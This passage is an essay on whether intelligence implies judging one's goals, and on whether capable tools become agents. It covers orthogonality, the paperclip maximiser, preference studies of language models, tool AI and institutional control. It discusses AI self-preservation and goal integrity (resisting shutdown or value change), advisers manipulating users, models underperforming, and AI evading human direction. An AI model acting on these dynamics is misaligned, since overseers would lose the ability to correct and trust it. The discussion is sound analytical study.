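David Hume denied that reason could judge final goals. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Reason can establish facts, including which actions lead to which results, but it can't determine what anyone should want. Hume allowed that a desire is unreasonable in a loose sense if it rests on a false belief, or if the person chooses means that won't work. Someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched may be making neither mistake, so Hume held that this preference is not contrary to reason. If intelligence is skill in reasoning, Hume's view implies that a monstrous goal is not a sign of low intelligence, and premise 3 is false.

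The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gave a Kantian reply in "The Normativity of Instrumental Reason" (1997), arguing that Hume can't even explain why people should take the means to their own ends. Suppose a woman wants to keep her teeth and knows this requires seeing a dentist, but stays at home because she is afraid. She seems to be acting irrationally. But if her end is whatever she wants most at the moment, then staying at home shows that she most wanted to avoid the drill, and she succeeded. On this account, nobody could fail to take the means to their ends. We can say she goes wrong only if keeping her teeth has some authority over her even while her fear is stronger. Korsgaard concluded that there can't be reasons to take means unless there are also reasons to have ends.

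A follower of Hume can answer that an end is a lasting desire, which a passing fear may override. The woman then fails by the standard of what she wants most of the time. In the same way, we can judge a chess program by whether it wins, without supposing that winning has any authority over it. Korsgaard's argument also shows at most that an agent must treat some ends as binding. Kantians need further arguments to rule out an agent that treats counting grains of sand as binding.

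### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to machines. His *orthogonality thesis* says that, in principle, a system could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The name compares intelligence and goals to the two axes of a graph, where any position on one axis can be combined with any position on the other. For instance, a chess program can become much stronger while its goal stays the same. The word "almost" allows for possible exceptions, such as a highly intelligent system whose goal is to be stupid.

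The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not whether developers will produce systems with arbitrary goals. Hume's theory would support the thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Someone could believe that moral knowledge motivates people and still think a machine could have the knowledge without the motivation.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at finding means to a given goal, which this reference calls instrumental intelligence. Legg and Hutter similarly define it as an ability to achieve goals in many environments. Premise 3 is false under any definition of this kind.

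A related idea, *instrumental convergence*, is that very different final goals lead to some of the same subgoals. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually do better if it stays in operation, becomes more capable and acquires more resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it's dead. A harmless-sounding goal could therefore bring a powerful system into conflict with people who want to switch it off.

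### Müller and Cannon's objection

The orthogonality thesis is part of a well-known argument that AI could cause human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

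They accept both premises, but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, because a superintelligence is supposed to do far better than people in virtually every domain. The second is about instrumental intelligence. The argument is then invalid, just as it would be invalid to conclude from "banks are beside rivers" and "my savings are in a bank" that my savings are beside a river. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't help, because orthogonality would then hold for one part of a superintelligent system's mind, and the rest might still affect its goals.

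This argument is about extinction, but it depends on the same question as premise 3. Müller and Cannon think a general intelligence would be able to reflect on its goals, and they give two main reasons.

One argument that intelligence includes judging one's goals is that people do this. Someone brought up to believe that the purpose of life was counting grains of sand could think it over and stop counting. People sometimes revise their goals for ethical reasons and then act on the new ones. It would be strange for a machine that exceeds humans in almost every ability to lack this one.

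The other reason concerns what Müller and Cannon call frames, the limits within which a system considers a problem. A chess program has no information beyond the board, so it can't threaten anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could play better with more computers, that computers need electricity, and that people might turn it off. A system that can consider all this should also be able to consider whether winning at chess matters. Müller and Cannon list thoughts a superintelligent Go player might have. They find it arbitrary that, in the standard story, the player can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but apparently not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

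They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier and general intelligence to a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose one battle to win the war.

But this general changes only a subgoal. She gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, and nothing in the example requires her to ask whether the war is worth winning. Müller and Cannon's other example, an adult who lets a child win at chess, has the same limitation. The adult presumably cared more about the child's enjoyment than about winning from the start. In both examples, people change subgoals in a wider frame, which machines can also do, without judging a final goal.

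### The paperclip maximiser

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. His main example, a standard one in this debate, is a superintelligent AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

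Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which such a system might fail to improve its goals. Häggström considers each in turn.

- It might be unable to reflect on its goals. He rejects this, because a superintelligent system can by definition think about anything that people can think about.
- It might be able to reflect but never do so. He considers this an open question. The system would certainly think about its subgoals. How often it thought about its final goal might depend on its design.
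- It might reflect but never revise its final goal. He thinks this is nearly right.
- It might revise its goal but not act on the new one. He rejects this too, since an AI system's goal is by definition what it acts to achieve.

The third case depends on how a system could compare two goals. Suppose the paperclip maximiser considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it still judges "better" by the number of paperclips. If it expects to make 10²⁰ paperclips by keeping its goal and 10⁶ by switching, it keeps its goal. It may know a great deal about ecosystems, but their value isn't part of the calculation. Protecting one's final goal from change, or *goal integrity*, is therefore a convergent subgoal.

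The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been something like "maximise paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then switch to that".

The maximiser would change its goal if it expected the change to lead to more paperclips. In another of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures it and reads its code. The captor threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser expects more paperclips if it agrees, so it rewrites its goal. It has used its old goal to choose the new one, and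 hasn't discovered that ecosystems are valuable. Häggström notes that the maximiser might refuse if it followed a disputed theory on which rational agents make themselves immune to blackmail.

The argument is convincing for a system with a single final goal that settles every comparison, but most people don't have such a goal. A lawyer who considers becoming a teacher can weigh her ambition against her love of children, and neither has to be the permanent standard for judging the other. Häggström himself doubts whether people have final goals in the strict sense. He thinks their willingness to try one purpose after another may be a sign that they are confused about what they want, and that the person who comes closest to the maximiser's dedication is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

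But many addicts would take a pill that removed their craving, while the maximiser would refuse one that made it indifferent to paperclips. The addict can reject his craving because he also wants other things, such as his mother's trust. The two differ in how many things they care about, which isn't obviously a difference in intelligence.

### What the Go player could believe

Häggström's answer about the Go player depends on two meanings of "accessible". A thought may be accessible to a system in the sense that the system can consider whether it is true, or in the stronger sense that the system can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player can consider anything people can, including the thought that killing everyone would be bad, but it may not agree. More intelligence makes some thoughts less accessible in the second sense, such as the thought that the moon is made of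 green cheese, because an intelligent system avoids believing false things.

The claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false if "negative utility" means "fewer games of Go won" and the number of wins is the same either way. The Go player's good reasoning would therefore lead it to reject the claim.

Häggström's interpretation fits some of the other thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list less well. One is that world domination would involve suppressing people, which may cause suffering. This is an ordinary prediction that a machine would need to make when planning to dominate the world. The Go player could know about the suffering without caring about it.

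### If there are moral facts

Müller and Cannon could reply that "bad" doesn't mean "bad for winning at Go". Häggström considers two other things it might mean: "against the Ten Commandments" or "leading to more suffering and less pleasure overall". The Go player could work out that killing everyone is bad in either sense and still not care.

For moral knowledge to change its goal, Häggström thinks three things would have to be true:

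1. There is an objectively correct morality that doesn't depend on anyone's goals (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is (his version of moral cognitivism).
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it (his version of moral internalism).

He calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If the third claim is false, a machine might write an excellent book on ethics and still pursue its goal of making paperclips. Kant held roughly that more rational beings understand morality better and are more motivated to follow it. Hume rejected the third claim. Aristotle would probably reject the second, since he thought that a bad character keeps even clever people from seeing the right aim.

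Cases of brain injury like EVR's suggest that people can know what to do without being motivated to do it. These cases don't refute the third claim, though, because it is about agents more rational than any human.

Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but can't disprove it. He admits that this makes his reply to Lindenfors slightly circular, because the reply assumes that a superintelligent system could keep making paperclips as its final goal. If the Tall Order is true, no such system is possible, because thinking about ethics would always lead it to give up that goal.

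Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a middle position, that a system's goal may shift as it reflects but there might be only a handful of stable goals on which it could settle. Reflection would then rule out many strange goals without leading every system to the same one. By contrast, the system could settle on almost any goal if orthogonality is true, and only on the correct morality if the Tall Order is true.

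A system with moral insight might still be dangerous. Bostrom imagines a case in which the correct morality is to maximise pleasure. Human brains are an inefficient way of producing it, so a moral superintelligence would have reason to convert them into something that produces more. He suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and nearly all the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure. Häggström concludes that the possibility of moral facts lowers the risk from AI without removing it. Müller and Cannon also expect that instrumental AI could do great damage, though they don't think it would be superintelligent.

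### Consistent preferences

Whether Häggström's argument applies to today's systems depends on whether they have final goals. Researchers usually look for these by asking models to choose between options. For the best-known study, *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which outcome they would prefer in each of many pairs, presenting every pair in both orders.

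They then tried to describe all of a model's choices with one scale. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which measures how much the utility varies from one choice to the next. The model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to that point. If two outcomes have averages of 1.2 and 0.4 and a variance of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first about 79 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts the model's choices, the more the model behaves as if it had a consistent ranking.

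The formula worked better for larger models. These models also rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options, but the rate for the largest models was below 1 per cent. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which no developer is likely to have intended.

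Another result resembles goal integrity. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more opposed to having their strong preferences reversed. But the models only stated this preference, and the researchers found no sign that current models actively resist having their values changed.

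Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a neat ranking of a fixed list proves little, because a model with real values should also respond sensibly when an option gets better. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive. One set might run from a treatment that barely eases a disease to one that cures it. They then compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. As the treatment improves, the model should never become less likely to choose it.

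GPT-5.4 passed this test in 41.3 per cent of cases with reasoning switched off and 58.6 per cent with it on. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller version, did better, with 54.1 and 74.3 per cent. The test is strict, because a single dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, it is hard to attribute firm values to a model that fails it so often. The improvement from reasoning matters for premise 3 because it suggests that ordering one's preferences depends partly on inference.

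### Preferences and effort

Models can state preferences without consequence, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. The models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome and preferred technical work to real estate. Almost all of them most liked questions that led to the kind of text they produced when free to write anything, which Wang and colleagues call "leisure" seeking.

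Wang and colleagues think training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But a model may prefer "leisure" simply because it chooses questions whose answers are the kind of text it was already most likely to write.

Their more capable models had more consistent preferences, whereas Ajayi and colleagues found no improvement with size. Both results could be right, since a model might rank a fixed set of tasks consistently but respond erratically when the options change. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which analyses about 150,000 queries, similarly finds that answers to a repeated question vary around a stable core. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offers more support for stable preferences. In its tests, models' choices depended on the economic content of the options and not on irrelevant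 details.

A goal should also affect how hard a system works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ranked the preferences of seven models and used the rankings to correctly predict 94.4 per cent of the choices they had held back for checking. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. They told each model that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was one the model had ranked high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three AI judges compared the texts without knowing which version each came from.

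| First version | Second version | How often the first version won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked highly | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have written better texts. In this test, then, the models tried harder when told to, but not when it would lead to an outcome they preferred.

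The models may not have believed in the sponsor, though that wouldn't easily explain why harmful outcomes made their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that companies had probably trained the models to avoid, so the poor work may have been a partial refusal. The results suggest that a model's consistent ranking of outcomes doesn't reliably predict what it will work for.

A final goal might still show up in other kinds of behaviour. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) made models choose between content they preferred and coins they could earn. The models responded differently, which suggests that not all of them were simply collecting coins. But the tests combined several costs and rewards, so it is hard to tell what each model was pursuing.

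### Agents left without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), the computer scientist Stefan Szeider told six models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. A harness restarted each model whenever it finished a response and passed its last note back to it. The models could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly and only when asked. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

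Unlike Laplane's patients, none of the models sat idle. In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project. One o3 agent read about how ants find food, invented an algorithm in which ants also leave a warning scent, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it checked the code by hand and found four bugs. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by rereading its notes. In the other seven runs, the model wrote philosophy about its own nature.

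The choice depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. No agent asked for greater capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended.

These agents at least set their own subgoals, since they chose what to do in far more detail than anyone had specified. It is less clear that they set a final goal, because the instructions described each model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose something to explore, which is itself a very loose assignment. Szeider attributes the three patterns to training data. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) likewise finds that the tasks agents invent follow the patterns in their training. Its agents sometimes failed to record that they had finished a task, and then set themselves the same task again.

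Human aims also come from outside sources, such as genes, parents and advertising, so an origin in training doesn't by itself show that an aim isn't the model's own. A better reason for doubt is that these experiments didn't test whether the agents would stick to their aims. Halfway through an agent's ant project, a researcher could offer it a different, equally easy topic, or a good argument that the project was pointless. If the agent dropped the project for any new suggestion, its aim would be only a passing preference. If it kept going after a trivial interruption but stopped after a good argument, that would be some evidence that it could judge its aims.

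### Less intelligent, or only different

Suppose a system never revises its goals. Whether this makes it less intelligent depends on why it doesn't.

An AI assistant might keep preparing slides for a meeting after the organiser has cancelled it, or try to cut a shop's staff and shorten its queues without noticing that the two goals conflict. These are failures of intelligence on any of the definitions above, and even Hume would call a desire unreasonable if it rested on a mistake of fact. But they are also failures of inference, so a better reasoner should notice that the meeting has been cancelled and that the queues are getting longer.

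The paperclip maximiser, by contrast, has made no mistake about the facts, and its one goal conflicts with nothing else it wants. It could explain why people think it is doing something terrible. Aristotle and nearly everyone else would deny that it was wise. But unless the Tall Order is true, further thinking wouldn't change its mind, and calling it unintelligent doesn't help us predict what it would be unable to do.

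This is a serious problem for premise 3. The parts of judging one's goals that clearly belong to intelligence, such as finding false assumptions and contradictions, are largely a matter of inference. Inference may not include caring about the right things, but it is doubtful that intelligence does either. If general intelligence does include caring about the right things, as Müller and Cannon's view suggests, the maximiser is a counterexample to premise 4. It can't judge its final goal, but it wouldn't need human direction because it already has a goal and can work out every step towards it alone. It would also have a reason to prevent humans from directing it.

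## Whether a capable tool turns into an agent

The paperclip maximiser needs no direction because it already has a goal and acts on it. At the other extreme, a model that only answers questions might reason better than anyone alive and still change nothing until someone acts on its answers. If such a model can continue only to answer questions as its reasoning improves, a tool could out-reason people and still need their direction. Some researchers expect good tools to become agents anyway, either because people will make them into agents or because good reasoning already involves acting.

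### From answers to actions

Turning a question-answering model into an agent takes little programming. The program that runs the model, called a harness, needs a goal, a memory, some tools and a loop. Suppose a bakery owner types "Get 20 sacks of flour here by Friday for under €400". The harness puts this sentence into the model's input, along with a list of commands the model can use.

1. The model writes a command to search for suppliers. The harness runs it and adds the result to the input: three mills, charging €360, €380 and €450.
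2. The model asks for the cheapest mill's delivery dates. The earliest is Monday.
3. The model saves a note that this mill is too slow, and checks the next one. It can deliver on Thursday, but only to customers with an account.
4. The model writes a command that opens an account in the bakery's name.
5. The model places the order, receives a confirmation and writes that the task is finished. The harness ends the loop.

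At each step the model only continues a text, as it does in a chat. The owner typed one goal, and the model produced the subgoals. One of them was to open an account, which the owner hadn't mentioned and might have wanted to know about beforehand. This example doesn't show that the system has a final goal, since it would presumably have stopped if the owner had typed "never mind" after step 2.

A programmer could turn this agent back into a tool by removing the commands that open accounts and place orders, so that the model would finish by recommending the second mill. Or the programmer could make the harness require the owner's approval before it sends anything to another company. Neither change would make the model worse at reasoning about flour.

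### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this kind of separation to criticise the Singularity Institute, an organisation that expected advanced AI to be an agent and wanted to give it safe goals. In a passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he offers Google Maps as an alternative to the agent model. It plans routes far better than he can, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick him into taking it.

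Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the result, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can write the tool version if they can separate the calculation from what follows. He thought this separation was possible for nearly all software and expected it to be possible for general AI.

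Karnofsky also answered some objections. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend how to collect them, and people could let it collect more by itself as they gained confidence in it. If it could improve its own design, it could do so for a fixed number of rounds and then stop. People might still build agents to gain power over others, but he argued that anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so the remedy was to stop them from launching the agents.

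*Tools versus agents* applies the distinction to an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would show both to a person. Karnofsky's proposal works well in this case because the person can easily tell which plan is bad.

### Answers nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, wrote *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* the same year. He pointed out that people often can't judge a plan by looking at it. If you ask a chess computer why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm that the protein will fold as predicted by reading the sequence.

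Designers could require the system to produce plans that people understand, but it would then have to predict what its user will believe, and it might choose explanations for their effect on the user. Yudkowsky borrows an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain and close, and the patient gives up and dies, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

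Whether a tool would do this depends on how its designers score it. Suppose surgery offers a patient a 70 per cent chance of recovery and drugs offer 60, but an honest description of surgery would frighten her into choosing the drugs. Scoring an adviser on whether she recovers would reward it for hiding the unpleasant details, but scoring it on the accuracy of the two percentages would not. Drexler (2019) draws this distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* between optimising for results and optimising for results given that the client takes a certain action. He adds that competition may still favour systems whose messages are too appealing.

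More broadly, Yudkowsky argued that a powerful tool and a powerful agent would be much alike inside. Both would need a model of the world, a way of searching for plans and some representation of the user. To out-plan humanity, either would also have to do original research. For example, researchers needed about 30 years, and programs they invented for the purpose, to solve any position of a Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves. Yudkowsky's argument is about what is possible, and it seems right, but it shows only that a tool could be as hard to design safely as an agent, not that it would start acting. He also allowed that Karnofsky's suggestion might turn out to be the right one.

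He also disputed that software normally waits for approval. A computer moves data around in its memory without anyone's permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input. People stay involved only where their advice is worth the delay. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's original post, said he routinely writes a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible.

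The history of language models gives some support to both sides. The models learned to discuss almost anything by predicting text, before developers commonly ran them in loops, so broad ability did not require agency. Developers then turned them into agents with fairly simple harnesses and more training.

### A separate scale for autonomy

Several researchers treat ability and autonomy as separate scales. The DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades autonomy by how work is divided between the user and the system.

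| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1 | Tool | A grammar checker |
| 2 | Consultant | Summarising documents on request |
| 3 | Collaborator | A chess program that plays against a student and analyses the games |
| 4 | Expert | A system that leads scientific work while people give feedback |
| 5 | Agent | A fully autonomous personal assistant |

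They hold that greater ability "unlocks" the higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people choose. For example, even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a driving examiner will want to test people in one that can't. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates ability from autonomy more explicitly. It describes how developers could run one agent at five different levels, with the same model, tools and request at each. At the lowest level the user directs everything, and at the highest the user only watches.

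In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre divides ability into generality and intelligence, and treats autonomy as a third property. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is intelligent in his sense, but has little generality or autonomy. A self-driving car has autonomy within a narrow task, and a chatbot has generality without much autonomy. Aguirre reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and thinks the combination of all three properties makes a system hard to control. He wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of them instead.

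Capability and autonomy aren't fully independent. Low capability limits useful autonomy, because a weak model with every permission will soon get stuck or do damage. But high capability doesn't require any minimum level of autonomy. The two are also easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. These tests can show how much a system could do alone, but not how much its developers let it do.

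### Choosing what to observe

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a tool could not match an agent even at reasoning. He says that what to compute, observe and try are all decisions, and that a system free to make them will learn faster and infer better.

Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees at which a new glue fails. If it must fix its list of tests in advance, it needs 1,023, one at each whole degree in between. If it can choose each test after seeing the last result, it can start at 512, go to 256 or 768 depending on whether the glue held, and keep halving the range. Ten tests are then enough, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For problems like this, the number of tests grows in proportion to the precision required when the list is fixed, but only with the logarithm of that precision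 when each test depends on earlier results.

AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind built in the 2010s, is a more impressive case. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, which let it try positions that weren't in those records, and it went from professional strength to superhuman. Branwen also argues that, in general, the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer. This assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

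Inference does involve choices, but Branwen uses the word "agent" very broadly. He counts attention, the mechanism that weights the fragments of a model's input, as a kind of action. That definition makes every language model an agent, including one that can only answer questions. But a model isn't pursuing anything in the world just because it gives some words more weight than others. The glue tests don't require much agency either. A tool could recommend each temperature and a technician could set the oven, and they would still need only ten tests. AlphaGo's moves affected nothing outside a simulated board.

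So the learning argument leaves room for a tool that acts only in a closed space. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem came close to this. Thousands of agents inside the system spent days choosing what to try, and the system gave mathematicians a proof. Someone who saw only the question and the answer could call the whole system a tool. For hard enough problems, a powerful tool will probably have agents inside it, and the practical difference between a tool and an agent is which of those inner agents' actions can reach the outside world. Restricting those actions matters a great deal, since Branwen also warns that planning processes inside a tool might discover dangerous subgoals and act on them.

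When an experiment has to happen in the real world, a person can act as the intermediary between the tool and the oven for ten tests, but not for ten million. Branwen's remaining argument is then mostly about time and money.

### The price of waiting for people

Branwen's economic argument is that people don't want good directions, they want to arrive. An agent can also replace the people who slow a process down. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, and the machine's part becomes *k* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

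1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to find bottlenecks. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to draft a reply to a customer and a person takes one minute to approve it, so *h* is 0.1. If drafting becomes 100 times faster, the whole process becomes about 9.2 times faster, and no improvement in drafting can make it more than 10 times faster. The person now takes up 92 per cent of the time, so a company gains more by removing her as the machine improves.

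The person directing a tool may also stop contributing anything useful. For some years people and chess programs played as teams, and the people improved the results by choosing among the programs' suggestions. Branwen reports that from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Eric Drexler expects these pressures to be weaker where they matter most. In his model, AI develops as a growing collection of services, such as translating a text or designing a part, and one of these services is developing new ones. Agents are among the products, but progress doesn't depend on them. The research that improves AI can use many specialised systems, so no single agent has to rewrite itself. Drexler also distinguishes strategic decisions from tactical ones, and sees little competitive incentive to hand the strategic ones to machines.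 He thinks human oversight of a design adds value, because a client who compares several options may find out what she wants.

Amdahl's law illustrates Drexler's point about strategy. If a project takes a year at today's speed and the board spends one day of it on the big decisions, removing the board saves less than 0.3 per cent of the time. But if AI systems cut the other 364 days to one, the board accounts for half of the total, and a competitor without a board finishes twice as fast. Boards may survive this, because speed isn't all that matters in deciding what to build. Still, Drexler's reassurance depends on the rest of the work staying fairly slow, or on clients caring more about getting what they want than about getting it first.

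All of this concerns incentives. An excellent tool could be possible, and work perfectly well, even if nearly every company will prefer agents.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most detailed recent design for such a tool comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. An inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X*. In outline, it computes

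P(Y given X) = Σ P(T) × P(Y given X and T),

where the sum runs over the theories *T*, and P(T) is the probability of each in the light of the data.

Suppose a gardener's lettuces are wilting. The world model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a fungus and 0.3 to dry soil. Watering would revive the lettuces with probability 0.1 if the cause is a fungus and 0.9 if it is dry soil. The probability that watering will work is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34. The system reports this number and has no goal that depends on whether anyone waters the lettuces.

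Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. Their design keeps the intelligence, allows very little ability to act, and tries to eliminate the preferences. Ideally, each question has a single correct probability, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. When a forecast could influence events, as an election forecast could, people can ask what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist.

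A real network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and it would have to choose which theories to consider, since nobody can list them all. Branwen's point about decisions applies here, although the aim of these decisions is accuracy. A harder problem is that the strongest reasoning models of 2026 got much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which Bengio and colleagues identify as one way language models become goal-directed. The 2025 paper is a research plan, with no trained system to show that the alternative can reason as well as these models. In June 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue it.

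Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could easily undo the design by repeatedly asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, having other software carry out the answers, and feeding back the results. This is the same loop as in the bakery example, with a different model. They propose that another copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer, and block it if the probability of harm is too high, but they say technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. They also think competition between companies and countries already favors more autonomous systems. They largely agree with Branwen about incentives but disagree with him about what is possible.

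### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has argued since 2023 that AI is a form of agency without intelligence, because it can complete tasks successfully without needing to be intelligent. In earlier work with Jeff Sanders, he counted something as an agent if it met three conditions, none of which requires understanding: it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can adapt the rules by which it changes.

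Floridi attributes much of AI's success to people adapting the world to it. A robotic lawnmower needs very little intelligence if someone has laid a wire around the lawn. Lean does something similar for mathematics by turning the vague question of whether an argument is convincing into one that a program can settle. This explanation is less persuasive for a system that comes up with a code no mathematician had thought of, and a reader may well want to call such a system intelligent.

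But even if Floridi is right that AI isn't intelligent, it doesn't follow that a system without general intelligence will stay a tool. That inference depends on the assumption that agents need intelligence. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital bought shares without needing to be intelligent, and lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

### Control as a matter of institutions

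In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system's intelligence doesn't settle who controls it. They distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. If a bank requires two other signatures for a €10 million transfer, a junior clerk can't make it alone, however well she reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit the power of AI systems in a similar way, with audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and no more access than a task requires. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them.

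They also dispute that competition always rewards the least supervised system. A company that deploys an unreliable agent may lose customers or face a lawsuit, so it has its own reasons to test a system on minor decisions before trusting it with important ones. This is a fair answer to Branwen when errors come to light quickly and harm the company that made them, but a weaker one when the damage takes years to appear or falls on someone else.

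Their approach doesn't require a definition of intelligence, just as a bank doesn't need one to require two signatures. But its success still depends partly on ability, because a clever enough clerk may forge the signatures or persuade her colleagues to sign. Institutions can control systems that are more capable than their staff, as shareholders control companies they could not run, but the controls have to work against whatever the system can do.

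### Limits and choices

The bakery's harness stops at step 4 and waits for the owner's permission. The programmer may have added this step to a model that would have handled the account well without it. Or the model may be so easy to fool that it would open an account with a fraudster if the owner didn't check. Only a trial without the permission step, in a setting where mistakes do no harm, would show which is true.

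None of the theoretical arguments gives a reason why a strong reasoner must depend on people for more than a goal. If a system has no final goal, somebody has to supply one, which is one of the five kinds of human direction and may take a single sentence. That sentence can be very loose, since the agents in Szeider's experiment found plenty to do after being told to choose something to explore. Whether the system needs help with the other four kinds depends on how good it is at formulating, steering and checking, which can improve, and on which actions its makers choose to allow.

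*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents by how little input they need from users and how little of their code developers write, and associates each higher level with more risk. Its title makes sense only if people can choose whether to build such agents, but no single person or company controls that choice. A company can sell its best model as a tool, and a customer can spend an afternoon writing the loop that turns it into an agent. If the company publishes the model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, it can't withdraw access later.

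## How much human direction AI systems need in practice

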